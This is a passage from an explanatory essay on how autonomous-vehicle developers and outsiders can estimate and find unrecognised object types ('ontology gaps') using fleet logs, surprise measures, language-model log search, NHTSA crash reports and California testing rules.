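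Koopman also defines edge cases very broadly. Unless equipment is defective, he counts any mistake by the car as evidence that its training on that situation was inadequate. The Waymo car's drive into floodwater would qualify, even though its software had detected the water. So a heavy tail of edge cases in this sense is not the same as a heavy tail of ontology gaps.

### The estimate depends on the categories

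The estimate depends on what engineers count as a type. If they sort 100,000 encounters into Uber's four classes, all four will occur thousands of times and the estimated chance of encountering a new type will be zero. If they record the exact colour, posture and position of everything, every encounter will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. Neither estimate is useful, even though both apply the formula correctly.

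Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrated the problem with recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the body made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Each refinement put a larger share of the same recordings in rarely seen states. The study is a limited guide to driving because it covers wearable sensors and hospital records, many of the recordings overlap in time, and the published shares come from observed frequencies, which give no weight to states that never occurred. But finer categories would have the same effect on driving data, because they divide the same number of recordings among more states.

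It is sensible to treat two driving encounters as the same type only if the car can safely make the same assumptions about both. Koopman gives an example of two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign but require different behaviour. In the first, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. In the second, a worker at roadworks holds a pole with a stop sign on it, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. The second scene would count as new only if the count included the relation between person and sign, not just the objects.

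The car's own labels can't serve as the types either. If the software labels a deer "pedestrian", the log gains another pedestrian and the estimate doesn't change. People, or a separate model with a wider vocabulary, have to label at least a sample of the encounters.

An estimate also applies only to the mix of traffic it was calculated from. Waymo met far more fast-moving scooter riders in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix than in Chandler, so an estimate from Chandler logs would have been unreliable for either. Seasons and local customs change the mix too. Koopman mentions Halloween, foot races and the chairs people use to reserve parking spaces. A company can calculate the estimate separately for each city and month, and keep safety drivers in its cars while the share of new types remains high.

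Even a good estimate of how often new types appear doesn't measure how dangerous they are. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that rare cases, even ones developers have never seen, aren't necessarily difficult, but that ISO 21448 requires developers to determine how much such cases add to the remaining risk. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the harm an error there could cause, but an engineer would have to guess the weight for a type nobody has seen.

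### Where to look in the logs

People can watch only a tiny part of a fleet's recordings, so companies need signals that show which recordings to review. They can start with the "other" class by having reviewers name the objects in a random sample. If a sample of 300 objects includes no people, then by the rule of three, people could still make up 1% of the class. For a fleet that records 10,000 such objects a day, that could mean 100 people a day.

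Engineers can also search for objects whose label keeps changing. In the Lyft data, this search would rule out about 98% of tracked objects. It would have suited Uber because its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. But the software may lose track of an object when its label changes. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) lists missed detections, broken tracks and switched identities among the errors in automatically generated tracks. If a person's track breaks at every change of label, the log records that person as several short-lived objects, each with a steady label, and the search misses them all.

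Disagreement between sensors is a similar signal. A search for camera detections that match nothing in the radar data could find crossing trucks like the one in Delray Beach in cases where the driver brakes in time. It would also return reflections and sensor noise, and it would miss objects that both sensors get wrong.

A more general method compares each forecast with what the object did next. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applies several measures of surprise to traffic recorded by Waymo's vehicles, including a car that cut in front of another and one that stopped abruptly during a turn. The simplest measure, surprisal, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the observed movement. If the software gives a cyclist a 90% chance of following the lane and a 1% chance of crossing it, following the lane scores 0.1 and crossing scores 4.6.

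This signal doesn't depend on object labels. A cyclist riding straight across Mill Avenue would have scored highly in Uber's logs even if the system had labeled the cyclist correctly throughout. However, the signal requires an accurate track, and it works poorly for hazards other than unexpected movement, such as floodwater or a closed lane.

Hard braking, swerving and takeovers by a safety driver are easy to find in a log. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a related search, in which the model Gemini 3.1 Pro screens clips and keeps those where something unusual clearly changed the vehicle's behaviour. This removes harmless oddities, such as a horse in a field, but also every clip in which the car should have reacted and did not. For most of its approach to Herzberg, Uber's car slowed only because of a planned turn, so applying this rule to the software's own driving might have rejected a near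 miss of the same kind.

Requests for remote assistance have the same bias. Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may never send a request. But the requests it does send can be very informative. For example, the Waymo car in Austin sent a question about the school bus that showed exactly which fact its software could not establish.

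### Searching logs with language models

Language models let engineers search for events in ordinary words. In the public challenge described in *SMc2f* (2026), researchers search 1,000 driving logs of 15 seconds each. AutoMine's language model turns a written description into a short program that checks the recorded tracks, and a vision-language model examines details that tracks don't contain. Someone still has to think of the description, and small differences in wording matter because "passing" and "overtaking" can describe different events.

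*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) avoids that last problem. Its search starts from written descriptions of driving scenes, and a language model extracts the elements each one mentions. The method then scores each element by inverse document frequency, usually ln(*N*/*m*) for an element found in *m* of *N* descriptions. An element in five of 100,000 descriptions scores 9.9, and one in half of them scores 0.7. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and selected 1,000.

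The same counts could also give the number of types seen only once, which is used in a Good–Turing estimate, without a fixed class list. But the search can't find an object that the description leaves out, and synonyms split one type into several. If one description mentions a "mobility scooter" and another an "electric wheelchair", the count may include two new types when one would be enough for planning.

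Xu and colleagues report the clearest published yield. Their search for Waymo's dataset left about 2,070 of 6.4 million miles after human review. Seven in ten matches were false alarms, but this is a minor drawback for a search that discards 99.9% of the recordings.

They do not report how many rare situations remained in the discarded miles. Finding out would require watching many of those miles. If reviewers watched 1,000 randomly chosen discarded miles and found no rare situations, they could conclude only that such situations made up less than 0.3% of the discarded miles. The discarded data could still contain up to about 19,000 miles of rare situations, nine times as many as the search had found.

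### What public crash reports show

Outsiders can't search company logs, but they can read crash reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Reports on crashes that meet specified criteria are due within five days and the rest are due monthly, according to NHTSA.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 of these crashes and compared the ones from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes with no second road user, such as hitting a pole or leaving the road, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. The driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human-driven share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable.

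If driverless cars often failed to recognise stationary objects, one would expect a higher share, so this is some evidence against a widespread problem, but it is weak evidence about categories. Human drivers leave the road for reasons unrelated to recognising objects, such as speeding and falling asleep. Jang also excluded parking lots and private property, where chains and gates are common. Comparing shares also can't show which group crashes more often per mile.

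*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) grouped 322 crashes by what the vehicle hit. The share of collisions with non-motorized vehicles and objects rose rapidly and passed 20% in 2023. Its authors presume this was because test vehicles had begun to encounter more varied traffic, but a fall in collisions with cars would also have raised the share.

Neither result shows whether the software misclassified anything, and the federal form has no field for the label the software gave an object. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the data up to mid-2025, lists 16 values for what the vehicle hit, including "Bus", "Animal", "Non-Motorist: Other" and "Other Fixed Object". A school bus would count as a bus, and a wheelchair user probably as "Non-Motorist: Other". The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit would count as a pickup truck,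 and that field would not show that it was facing backwards. Another field records that a person was crossing the road, but not whether there was a crosswalk. For studying perception, the form has ontology gaps of its own, and the California DMV uses the same definitions for its collision reports.

Companies also interpret the categories differently. When a car has no driver, Waymo lists the operator as "None", while Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. According to NHTSA, some companies had also reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

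Each report includes a narrative that could fill these gaps, but the companies write the narratives and often leave facts out. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form listed a police agency, the narrative didn't mention the police. Jang used a language model to code the narratives, and its coding tended to follow the company's framing. It identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed this. If a company leaves a wrong label out of the narrative, neither a person nor a model can recover it from the text.

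### California's disengagement reports and their replacement

Disengagement reports record when a test vehicle's software gives up control or the safety driver takes over. In principle, they are a better source than crashes for finding gaps, because the driver often prevents the harm. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reports can't be used to rank companies, because companies choose their own routes and differ in what they report. For the same reasons, we can't use the totals to estimate how often a type of object causes trouble.

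California is moving to other measures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces reporting of system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The legal blog Inside Global Tech explains that what each company must report depends on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. According to the DMV, companies and others had asked the state to count system failures instead of disengagements, to avoid excessive reports about routine events.

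Outsiders can use mileage to calculate incident rates, and reports of immobilized cars can reveal harm that crash data miss. Koopman and Widen (2024) note that robotaxis in San Francisco have interfered with emergency responders, sometimes by stopping in situations they could not handle. Counts of system failures may be less useful for finding ontology gaps, because software that follows a bad rule, as Uber's did in Tempe, does not necessarily malfunction.

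### Finding a gap before launch

Companies can collect most of the signals described above both before and after they remove the safety driver, but only the earlier data can reveal a gap before the public depends on the software. Test driving with a safety driver is the most realistic source of that earlier data. However, once the driver takes over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. Test driving also exposes other people to the risk, as it did in Tempe.

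In shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and plans a path while a person or an older version of the software drives. Engineers then look for moments when the plan differs from how the car is driven. Waymo could have run its August 2025 release this way around stopped school buses, and might have found it planning to move off where the old version waited, even if nobody suspected the rule about priority vehicles. Engineers learn less from shadow mode about what would happen after the plan and the driving diverge, because other road users respond to the car's actual movements and not to the plan.

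Simulation can repeat a known case thousands of times with different speeds, positions and labels. It doesn't reveal new kinds of object unless they are added to the simulator by a person or from a recording.

Driverless operation supplies far more data, including the events behind many of Waymo's recalls, but by then the software with those gaps was already on public roads. A company can use what it learns there to prevent failures in later software or in the next city, if the traffic is similar enough. Studies don't always separate this data from data collected before launch. Xu and colleagues searched recordings that mix manual and autonomous driving, so their results don't show how much a company could have found before launch.

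California's new rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to launch a commercial service with cars. Companies must also submit a safety case, and many drive much further than the minimum. But on mileage alone, 50,000 miles without a particular failure is compatible with that failure happening once every 17,000 miles. At Waymo's pace in October 2025, about two million miles a week, that rate would mean about 120 failures a week.
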